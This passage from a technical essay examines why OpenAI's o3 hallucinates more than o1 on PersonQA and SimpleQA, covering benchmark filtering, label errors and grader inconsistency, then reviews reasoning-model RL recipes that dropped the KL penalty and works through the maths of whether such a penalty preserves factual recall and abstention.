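The models almost certainly had no web access in OpenAI's tests. A May copy of OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), hosted on another site, describes its PersonQA and SimpleQA results as performance without browsing. OpenAI published the hub four weeks after the o3 card and says the hub's results also appear in system cards.

Switching browsing off for both models doesn't make the comparison quite even. OpenAI built o3 to search the web while it reasons, whereas o1-preview had no internet access when OpenAI described it in 2024. OpenAI suggests in the report on its joint exercise with Anthropic that models optimised to work with browsing may struggle without it. Such a model might have learned to commit to a first guess because it could normally look the answer up. This would raise o3's hallucination rate relative to o1's because of the training tasks,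 whatever KL coefficient OpenAI used.

OpenAI's later tests on open-ended questions show how much o3 depends on the web when it writes about people. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, about 5.7% of o3's claims in biographies appear to be false. In the companion chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the figure is 24.2%. On questions about broad concepts, the rate rises only from 4.5% to 5.9%. (Matching these bars to o3 takes some inference. They fit the card's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.)

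Training with a browser may not explain why o3 answers so readily. GPT-4.1, a chat model, attempted 99.3% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, the same share as o3, and GPT-4o attempted 97%. OpenAI's models thus commonly answer nearly every question, and the o1 generation looks more like the exception. On the original SimpleQA, o1-preview left 9% of questions unattempted and o1-mini 28%, compared with about 1% for each of the GPT-4o models. An explanation may instead need to cover why the o1 models declined so often and why o3 stopped doing so.

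OpenAI also doesn't state how much reasoning it allowed each model in these tests. Developers can choose among several effort settings for these models, and testing o3 at one setting and o1 at another would mix the effects of training and longer thinking. Longer thinking could lower the hallucination rate by helping a model detect its uncertainty, or raise it by leading the model to answer despite that uncertainty.

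### What is known about PersonQA

OpenAI hasn't published PersonQA's questions, their number, the prompt or the grader's instructions. OpenAI's report on the joint exercise has the closest thing to a description, but it is of a "Person Hallucinations Test (v4)". OpenAI doesn't say whether this is PersonQA under a new name, a successor or a separate test. The version number at least shows that OpenAI revises such tests.

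OpenAI generates the prompts for this test from templates, using structured data from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Some prompts ask for one fact, such as the date to put in a person's infobox, and others ask for a short biography. The facts include birth dates, citizenship, spouses and doctoral advisers. A model may decline to answer, but one wrong detail makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

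If PersonQA uses the same any-error rule, longer answers will have higher hallucination rates even when each claim is equally reliable. For example, if 97% of a model's claims are true and its errors are independent, a biography with five claims will contain at least one error 14% of the time, and one with ten claims 26% of the time. OpenAI's remark that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" could refer to longer answers as well as fewer abstentions. In that case, the error rate among attempts would also overstate the decline in o3's reliability. OpenAI hasn't published the length of either model's answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

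OpenAI found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better than o3 and o4-mini on the Person Hallucinations Test. In one example it gives, o3 erred by accepting a false premise rather than by misremembering a fact. The prompt asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and publisher who died in 1990. o3 replied that they had had no effect because he was dead, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise. If PersonQA contains many prompts like this one, its hallucination rate partly measures how readily a model accepts false premises.

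Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the gaps between models on PersonQA. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for that test, though it computes them for the dangerous-capability tests in its o3-mini card. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a gap between 16% and 33% would be statistically significant with about 50 questions. The gap in error rates among attempts is smaller and would need about 200, but a test with fewer questions than that would be surprisingly small. For SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, the same formula gives a margin of about 2 points either way for a difference between two models. o3's 2-point lead in accuracy there is borderline, while the 7-point gap in hallucination rate is well outside the margin.

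### How SimpleQA's questions and labels affect the scores

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA to be hard for OpenAI's own models. A human trainer wrote a question, looked at answers to it from four OpenAI models, and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the collection period, all four were versions of GPT-4. (In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company describes the requirement slightly differently, as applying to most questions and to errors by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.)

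A test chosen in this way is biased against the models used to filter its questions, and probably against their close relatives. *SimpleQA Verified* allows a rough estimate of the bias because Haas and colleagues filtered the original questions again, at several stages favouring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while the F-score of o3, which was not used in the filtering, was 1.9 points higher. The second round of filtering therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 5 points relative to o3's. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each scored about 4 points lower on the new set.

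If o1 is more similar than o3 to the GPT-4 models used to filter the original SimpleQA, the test exaggerates o1's errors more than o3's and understates the rise in hallucination between them. If the two are equally similar to those models, the bias cancels out. Wei and colleagues give some evidence that the bias isn't large, since Anthropic's models, which weren't used in the filtering, also scored poorly.

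Some of the answers in SimpleQA are wrong or disputed. Wei and colleagues asked a third trainer to answer 1,000 of the questions and examined every mismatch with the reference answer. They concluded that about 3% of the questions have real problems, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left after their earlier filtering, or 12%, as ambiguous or in conflict with other sources. The 12% figure can't be applied to SimpleQA as a whole, because the filtering had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong. As Haas and colleagues cleaned up the labels and allowed reasonable margins on numerical answers, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4.

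Incorrect labels inflate every model's hallucination rate but barely affect the comparison between o1 and o3. If 3% of labels are wrong, a model that attempts every question will have at most 3 answers per hundred questions wrongly marked false. For a model that attempts 91% of questions, as o1 did, the maximum is about 2.7, a difference of about 0.3 percentage points.

SimpleQA is also repetitive. It has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which make up 2.7% of the test, and a third of all its answers are dates. A model that started guessing those founding dates would raise its attempt rate by nearly 3 points on those questions alone. The repetition also makes the true margin of error somewhat wider than it would be for 4,326 independent questions.

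The grader is a bigger worry, because it decides whether a response counts as a false answer or an abstention. SimpleQA's creators used a ChatGPT model as the grader and disagreed with it on only 2 of the 300 responses they read. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose marks varied most. Its marks were inconsistent for soft refusals, hedged answers and responses claiming that the information doesn't exist. A model that declines indirectly could therefore be marked as giving a false answer, when a plain "I don't know" would have counted as an abstention.

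Grading can err in a model's favour too. In its joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI gives an example, quoted only in part, in which Claude Opus 4 called the second video uploaded to YouTube "difficult to identify". The grader marked the response correct, although SimpleQA is supposed to have one right answer per question. Nobody has measured whether o1 and o3 phrase their refusals differently, so it is unknown which model such errors favour. The effect is probably small for o3 on SimpleQA, since o3 almost never declines to answer there. On PersonQA, o1 declined 37% of the questions, and a grader that misread some of those refusals as false answers would have made o1 look worse than it was.

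### A comparison that would isolate training

To attribute a difference to training, researchers would need to give the same test and prompt to two models trained from the same base model, with only one training setting changed, such as the KL coefficient. Sharing a base model removes differences in size, pretraining data and cutoff. Using the same prompt and reasoning effort removes differences in how much each model thinks and how strongly the prompt encourages it to abstain. Both sets of answers would also have to be scored by the same grader at the same time.

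The results should include grades for both models and the base model on every question. A table could then show how many of the base model's correct answers became false after each run, and how many of its abstentions became guesses. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the rates vary by chance. Repeating the test with explicit permission to say "I don't know" would show whether a model that guesses can still recognise the questions it's likely to get wrong.

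OpenAI's o3-mini system card covers two models with a shared base, a near-final checkpoint and the launched model, which differ only by small additions to post-training. OpenAI reports PersonQA results only for the launched model, though the two were probably too similar for a comparison to reveal much. Comparing o3 with the model it started from would be far more informative, because it would show the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pretraining. Isolating the effect of the KL penalty would still take a second training run.

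## Which reasoning-model recipes removed or shrank the penalty, and why?

OpenAI doesn't disclose its training objective, but many developers of open reasoning models publish theirs. Since early 2025, many of them have set the KL coefficient to zero. Others have kept a very small penalty or updated the reference model as the policy changed. Their stated reasons concern mathematics scores, stability and computing requirements, not factual recall.

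### DAPO

*DAPO* began as an attempt to match a DeepSeek result. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and scored 47 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A first attempt with ordinary GRPO scored 30. The final recipe, published in March 2025, scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

The team argues for removing the KL penalty in only a few sentences of the paper. Training on human preferences aims to adjust the model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. A model that learns to write long chains of thought can move a long way from its starting point, so the team concludes that the restriction is unnecessary.

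The model clearly had to change somewhat, since it scored close to zero on AIME before training and almost never checked or revised its own steps until it learned to do so during training. But the argument doesn't show that all of the change was useful. A policy may need to change greatly in how it solves geometry problems without needing to change its answer about a chemist's birth year.

The recipe also makes four other changes to GRPO:

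- It raises the upper clipping limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Under the ordinary limit, the policy's answers to a question were becoming nearly identical. The limit mostly held back improbable tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach 1.2 times that.
- It keeps drawing questions until the batch contains only those with both right and wrong answers, which the team calls dynamic sampling. Without a KL penalty, the other questions would contribute nothing.
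- It gives every token in the group the same weight. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, and long stretches of gibberish get off lightly.
- It penalises overlong answers gradually. The deduction starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

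The team added these changes one at a time. Ignoring answers that had hit the length limit raised the score from 30 to 36, the higher clipping limit raised it to 38, the gradual length penalty to 41, equal token weights to 42, and dynamic sampling to 50. None of these steps was removing the KL penalty, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing it. That effect is mixed into the later gains if the baseline included the penalty; otherwise, the comparison gives no information about it.

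Comparing a model trained with DAPO to one trained with ordinary GRPO therefore can't isolate the effect of the KL term, on either math or factual tests. The higher clipping limit is an especially serious confound because it also lets the policy move faster. Clipping mattered in these runs because the team made 16 updates from each batch of answers.

### Other recipes, with and without the penalty

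Several other open recipes that appeared within weeks also dropped the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which sets the KL coefficient to zero throughout and corrects two biases in how GRPO weights answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training pretrained models directly with PPO and no KL penalty. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Skywork-OR1's developers dropped the penalty after testing it.

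*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as other recipes without a KL penalty. It also describes Light-R1 and Logic-RL, whose developers kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements.

Larger projects split the same way. Mistral's Magistral, MiniMax-M1 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 have no KL penalty, while DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA's ProRL and DeepSeek-V3.2 have one in some form. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's 2026 model Kimi K2.5 uses online policy mirror descent. This method penalises distance from a recent version of the policy, which is updated during training.

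| Recipe | KL coefficient | Main reason given | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 0 | Long reasoning takes the policy far from its start anyway | Mathematics |
| Dr. GRPO (Liu and colleagues) | 0 | Checkable reward; saves memory and computation | Mathematics |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 0 | Better scores and longer answers without it | Mathematics, science |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0 in the final recipe | Penalty pulled the policy back to the reference model | Mathematics, code |
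| Magistral | 0 | Policy diverges anyway; a second model costs too much | Mathematics, code, science |
| MiniMax-M1 | 0 | Follows other recent recipes | Wide range, including SimpleQA |
| Olmo 3 | 0 | Freer updates, with no loss of stability | Wide range, including PopQA |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001, with a periodically refreshed reference model | Stability | Wide range, including SimpleQA |
| ProRL | Above 0, with reference resets | Stability over long training | Mathematics, code, science, logic |
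| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by subject | Subjects benefit from different strengths | Mathematics, code, agent tasks |
| Kimi K2.5 | Penalty towards a recent policy | Limits the size of each step | Wide range |

DeepSeek-R1's coefficient is one fortieth of the 0.04 that DeepSeek had used in *DeepSeekMath*, and each refresh of the reference model resets the measured distance to zero. ProRL does the same when the policy has moved so far that the penalty begins to cancel out the reward, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. These penalties, like Kimi K2.5's method, therefore don't limit how far the policy eventually moves from the original model.

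DeepSeek-V3.2's approach is the most relevant to factual accuracy because it allows the strength of the KL penalty to vary by subject. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. A developer could in principle weaken or drop the penalty for mathematics and still use a stronger one on questions about people.

Some of the finished models have published scores on factual questions, but those scores can't show how the models would have done with a different KL coefficient.

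### The reasons for dropping it

Liu and colleagues give the fullest argument for dropping the penalty when rewards are checkable. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution works equally well however unusual the reasoning is, so the penalty no longer has to keep the policy close to text that a reward model can judge.

This is a good reason to expect that mathematics training won't collapse without the penalty, but not that all the model's other abilities will survive. The program grades only the final answer, so if the policy's recall of biographies deteriorated during a run on mathematics problems, the reward would stay the same.

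The argument also doesn't cover all the training now done without a penalty. Wolfe notes that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning includes general chat as well as mathematics, code and instruction following. General chat has no answer key, so its reward has to come from something more like a human judgement, and the KL penalty was meant for that kind of reward.

A more straightforward reason to remove the penalty is that it takes extra memory and compute. Calculating it requires keeping a frozen reference copy of the model in memory. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, that copy takes up 64 gigabytes. The copy must also process every answer that the policy generates.

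The processing is probably the smaller burden. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) measured the processing time of a method that requires one extra pass through the model for each answer, as a reference model does. Over 200 steps with a model of 4 billion weights, the update phase took 15.20 GPU-hours, compared with 15.13 for GRPO without the extra pass. The method also shortened the answers, which would hide some of the added time. Generating the answers took about twice as long as the updates.

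The remaining reason is that the penalty limits learning. Liu and colleagues state only that removing it could improve performance, citing *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They used a coefficient of zero in all their experiments, so they ran no comparison of their own.

### What the penalty does to mathematics scores

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of two forms of the KL penalty, one subtracted from the reward and the other included in the objective. The version with neither had the best average score, and its answers grew longest during training.

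They count the longer answers as an advantage, which is open to question. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO can lengthen answers even when the reasoning doesn't improve. It averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token, and the policy can learn to give longer wrong answers. They found the same averaging in several popular PPO implementations. Longer answers are therefore weak evidence that dropping the KL penalty improved the reasoning, and the benchmark scores are better evidence.

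The Skywork team ran a more controlled comparison. It took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for one stage with a KL coefficient of 0.001. It then ran a second stage twice from that checkpoint, once with the same coefficient and once with zero. With the penalty, the policy moved rapidly back towards the reference model, and the KL divergence fell almost to zero. That run's AIME 2024 score levelled off, according to the summary in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*.

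The same coefficient made little difference in an experiment by Han and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, with a coefficient of either 0.001 or zero, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests. Their "GRPO" is the Dr. GRPO variant with the penalty restored. They also tried adding a bonus to the reward, either for brevity or, in the "self-aligned reward", for answers that are much more predictable to the model when it sees the question than when it doesn't. The self-aligned reward tends to favour short, relevant answers.

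| Reward | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Answer length with penalty (tokens) | Answer length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 53.37 | 53.97 | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64 | 52.82 | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.13 | 53.31 | 602 | 560 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 41.48. Plain GRPO with the penalty raised that by about 12 points, and dropping the penalty added another 0.6. Two thirds of that last gain comes from a single test, GSM-Symbolic, and the score on AIME problems fell slightly. There is only one figure per setting, so the 0.6 points could easily be chance.

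Han and colleagues think that removing the penalty lets each policy optimize further for whatever dominates its reward. In plain GRPO correctness dominates, so accuracy rises, while in the self-aligned reward the bonus dominates, so answers get shorter and accuracy falls by 0.8 points. The differences are too small to prove this explanation, but it fits the argument from checkable rewards, since the penalty seemed to help only where part of the reward could rise without better answers.

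In a separate run, Han and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the self-aligned reward alone, and its average accuracy fell from 53 to 21, with answers of about 84 tokens. Their standard settings include a KL coefficient of 0.001, so a penalty of that size was probably in place and did not prevent the collapse.

The Skywork and Qwen3 results also show that the coefficient alone doesn't determine how tightly the penalty constrains a model. At 0.001, the Skywork policy returned almost to its starting point, while the Qwen3 policy could learn nearly everything it would have learned without the penalty. A likely reason is that the Skywork model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and had less reward left to gain, so even a weak penalty outweighed it.

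These experiments suggest that dropping the penalty does little harm to mathematics scores and sometimes improves them substantially. But the gains are hard to compare across recipes, and all the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

### Penalties that preserve more of the original model

Some researchers accept that the usual penalty works badly but blame the choice of divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that training on checkable answers often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The trained model has settled on one way of answering and lost others that the original model could find.

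The standard KL penalty does little to stop this. It is called reverse KL because the policy comes first in the formula, and it stays small when the policy stops doing something the reference model often did. Forward KL, which puts the reference model first, penalizes the same change heavily.

In the chemist example, the reference model names a year half the time. When the trained policy does so 99% of the time, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. At 99.9%, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, almost its maximum in this example, while forward KL rises to 2.76 and has no upper limit. Researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" because it pushes the policy to keep some probability on every output the reference model might produce.

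Li and colleagues built this idea into a method called DPH-RL:

1. Before training, the original model answers each question several times.
2. Questions that it nearly always gets right, such as at least six times out of eight, go into one set, and the rest go into another.
3. On the harder set, the policy trains on the reward alone, with no divergence penalty.
4. On the easier set, a penalty keeps the policy likely to produce the correct answers that the original model gave. The penalty uses either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

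The method stores the original model's answers in advance, so it doesn't need a reference model in memory during training. This addresses the objection about computing resources.

They tested it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training questions, Spider contains queries from a different source, and the mathematics column averages six tests unrelated to the training. In every column except the first, a question counts as solved if any of several attempts is right.

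| Training | Bird, single attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

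The standard penalty preserved some of the lost solutions on Bird, but the run that used it scored about 4 points lower on mathematics than either run without a penalty. This counts against the idea that dropping the penalty is what damages abilities outside the training subject, since keeping it made the damage worse in this experiment.

The gap is somewhat uncertain because nearly two thirds of it comes from AIME 2024, where it amounts to three questions, and another small competition, where it amounts to two. But scores also fell on a larger set of olympiad problems, from 41.8 to 33.8. The effect didn't appear when the researchers trained and tested a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics. Its average was about 68 with or without the standard penalty, and 70 to 71 with DPH-RL.

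The two versions of DPH-RL kept the original model's mathematics score almost intact. That makes them a promising way to protect abilities that the training doesn't exercise, though none of these tests measures factual recall. The method would also have to change to protect abstention, because it stores only correct answers to questions the model nearly always gets right, and "I don't know" never counts as correct.

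### Limiting each step instead

Yao and colleagues defend divergence control for a different purpose, to keep training stable from one update to the next. They want to limit the difference between the policy and the recent version of it that generated the answers. The two differ slightly even before any update, because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model.

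They argue that the ratio used in ordinary clipping is a poor guide to this distance. A token that goes from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, although hardly any probability has moved. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the usual limits, although 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens. Their replacement, called DRPO, maximizes for each token

$$
\rho_t A_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu_t(\rho_t-1)^2
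$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio, $A_t$ is the advantage and $\mu_t$ is the token's probability under the version that wrote the answer. For a positive advantage, the expression is largest when the token's probability has risen by $\delta$. Beyond that point the gradient pushes the probability back down, whereas clipping would only stop pushing it up.

They compared methods on mathematics problems in six combinations of model and numerical precision. With no limit on the updates, performance dropped during training in three of the six. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 25% to 17%. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six, and in further tests it did better than an ordinary KL penalty towards the recent policy.

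These results are good evidence that training needs some limit on each step, but they don't show that the policy should be kept near the original model. DRPO measures distance only from the version that generated the latest answers, so, as with clipping, many small steps can still add up to a large change.

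## Could a KL penalty protect factual knowledge in principle?

Unlike clipping and DRPO, a KL penalty towards the original model pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves away. This could protect factual knowledge, because a policy that stays close to the original model should keep the facts learned in pretraining. How much it would keep depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$, and a short calculation gives the amount for training that runs to completion.

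### The policy that the penalty favours

For a single question, the policy divides its probability among all possible outputs $y$. With a KL penalty, training looks for the division that maximizes

$$
\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}
$$

where $R(y)$ is the output's score. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This means that $R(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ must have the same value for every output. Solving for $\pi$ gives

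$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}
$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the full derivation. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

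The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep their relative odds. If one output scores higher by $\Delta R$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$. If every output to a question earns the same reward, the optimal policy on that question is the reference model, however small $\beta$ is.

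When right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 72 billion at *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the coefficient needed for a chosen share of right answers. For the optimal policy to be right 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Most reasoning recipes use far smaller values, so their optimal policies are almost always right on the training questions.

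As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its right answers scaled up proportionally. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective gives the same value to every policy that is always right, including one that solves each problem in only one way. In theory, even a tiny penalty helps by favouring the always-correct policy closest to the reference model.

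### A worked example with abstention

Suppose a model gets the birth year right for 20% of the obscure chemists it's asked about when it guesses, and can't tell which guesses are right. With an outcome-only reward, a right year scores 1, while a wrong year and "I don't know" both score 0. Answering therefore scores 0.2 on average, and abstaining scores 0.

If the policy can only choose whether to answer, the average reward replaces $R$ in the formula, which multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The table shows the optimum for a reference model that answers half of these questions. The last column applies the same coefficients to a maths problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time, assuming the policy can learn to solve it.

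| KL coefficient | Odds of answering multiplied by | Attempt rate | Hallucination rate (false, of all questions) | Success on the maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 48% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 99.3% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | $e^{200}$ | almost 100% | 80% | almost 100% |

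At the coefficients that reasoning recipes commonly use, the optimal policy almost never abstains on these questions. A coefficient of 0.5 would preserve most of the abstention, but would also limit success on the maths problem to 65%. For a harder problem, which the reference model solves 5% of the time, the limit would be 28%. Reasoning training is meant to improve performance on such problems, so developers have good reason to avoid a coefficient that large.

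A KL penalty preserves abstention better on questions where guesses are almost never right. If only 2% of guesses were right, training with a coefficient of 0.04 would multiply the odds of answering by just 1.6, but a coefficient of 0.001 would still multiply them by almost 500 million. The penalty is weaker than this in standard GRPO, which enlarges the reward by dividing it by the group's standard deviation. That deviation is at most 0.5 for scores of 0 and 1, and much smaller when right answers are rare.

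By design, the policy in the example can't change which year it names. Without that restriction, the optimum would put nearly all its probability on the right year, and the odds of a wrong year against "I don't know" would stay at 4 to 5. A model can reach that optimum on its training questions by memorising the answers, but knowing one chemist's birth year doesn't help it with another's. A habit of answering can carry over to new questions, so the restricted version is the better guide to a test like PersonQA, provided that the training rewards guessing.

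### Training stops before the optimum

Real training runs stop far short of the optimum, so a small penalty may still slow the drift. In the chemist example, the reward pushes the model towards answering in proportion to 0.2, and the penalty pushes back in proportion to $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of answering. When the attempt rate has risen from 50% to 95%, the log-odds have changed by 2.94, so a coefficient of 0.04 cancels 59% of the reward's push, while a coefficient of 0.001 cancels only 1.5%.

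The KL penalty has no effect at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It matters most late in training, or whenever the policy has little left to learn from the reward, as in the Skywork run, where the policy drifted back to the reference model.

The formula also assumes that the policy can take any form, which a real network can't. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a toy model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't reproduce the ideal policy, which would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences.

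With a coefficient of 0.2, the toy model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. Dymetman found that the same model could have come much closer to the ideal policy, but the objective favoured accuracy over closeness. A large language model is less limited because it can condition on all the text it has generated. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for such models, not a guarantee.

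*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out a further difficulty with sampling, which is that once an old behaviour becomes rare, a batch of the policy's own outputs may contain no examples of it. If the policy says "I don't know" 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no abstentions. The paper proposes mixing in a small share of genuine samples of the old behaviour, weighted so that the objective stays the same.

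### Maths prompts and questions about people

The KL penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. If those prompts are maths problems, the penalty can protect the model's answers about chemists only through weights that the model uses for both.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection directly. They study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. GRPO measures KL divergence on prompts from the new task, whereas forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. They prove a limit on the damage:

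$$
\big|\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)\big|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)}
$$

Here $\eta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the average score on the old task, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy before the new training, and $\pi$ is the policy after it. $B$ is the largest possible difference in score between two answers, and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on text that $\tilde\pi$ writes in response to prompts from the old task.

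Suppose the old task consists of factual questions with answers of up to 10 tokens, scored 0 or 1, and the policy has drifted by 0.001 nats per token on them. Accuracy can have changed by at most 7 percentage points. If the model writes up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the limit rises to 100 points, which doesn't rule out any change. These are worst-case limits, and the actual change could be far smaller. But a KL penalty measured on maths prompts doesn't guarantee even these limits for questions about people, unless the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

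Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They report that GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and that it slowed learning on the new tasks. Their alternative, which needs no old data, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that those weights matter most for the old behaviour.

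A KL penalty on training text sometimes protects unrelated abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes using supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to teach models the content of 5,000 synthetic news passages. The mathematics score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 37 to 24 without the penalty, but only to 36 with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The same coefficient helped the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much less, whose score fell from 50 to 24 without the penalty and to 28 with it.

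Developers could protect answers about people more directly by applying the penalty to questions about people and giving those answers no reward. The optimal policy on those questions would then match the reference model exactly, for any penalty coefficient above zero. Developers would need to choose questions that cover the knowledge they want to keep, and the same weights would still have to satisfy both the penalty and the maths reward.

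### What staying close would preserve

Even a penalty measured on the right questions would preserve the reference model's errors along with its knowledge. Suppose the reference model gives a chemist's birth year as 1912 in 60% of its answers and gives the correct year, 1921, in 20%. If the reward doesn't concern this question, the optimal policy still gives the wrong year three times as often as the right one. A penalty can keep the hallucination rate near the reference model's, but that rate may already be high. If the reference model is a pretrained model that rarely says "I don't know", the penalty also has little abstention to preserve.

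KL divergence doesn't distinguish a lost fact from a lost abstention either. The following policies all start from the same reference model:

| Policy | Right year | False year | "I don't know" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 |
| Guesses instead of abstaining | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Has lost the fact | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Abstains instead of guessing | 45% | 1% | 54% | 0.08 |

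The policy that guesses and the one that has lost the fact diverge equally from the reference model and hallucinate at the same rate. The last policy is more reliable than the reference model, but the KL term still penalizes it for changing. A KL penalty discourages change in general, so it helps only when the changes it prevents would have been harmful.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

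The best evidence for staying close to the starting model comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. These included MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but substantially weakened the old ones, while reinforcement learning left the old ones nearly unchanged.

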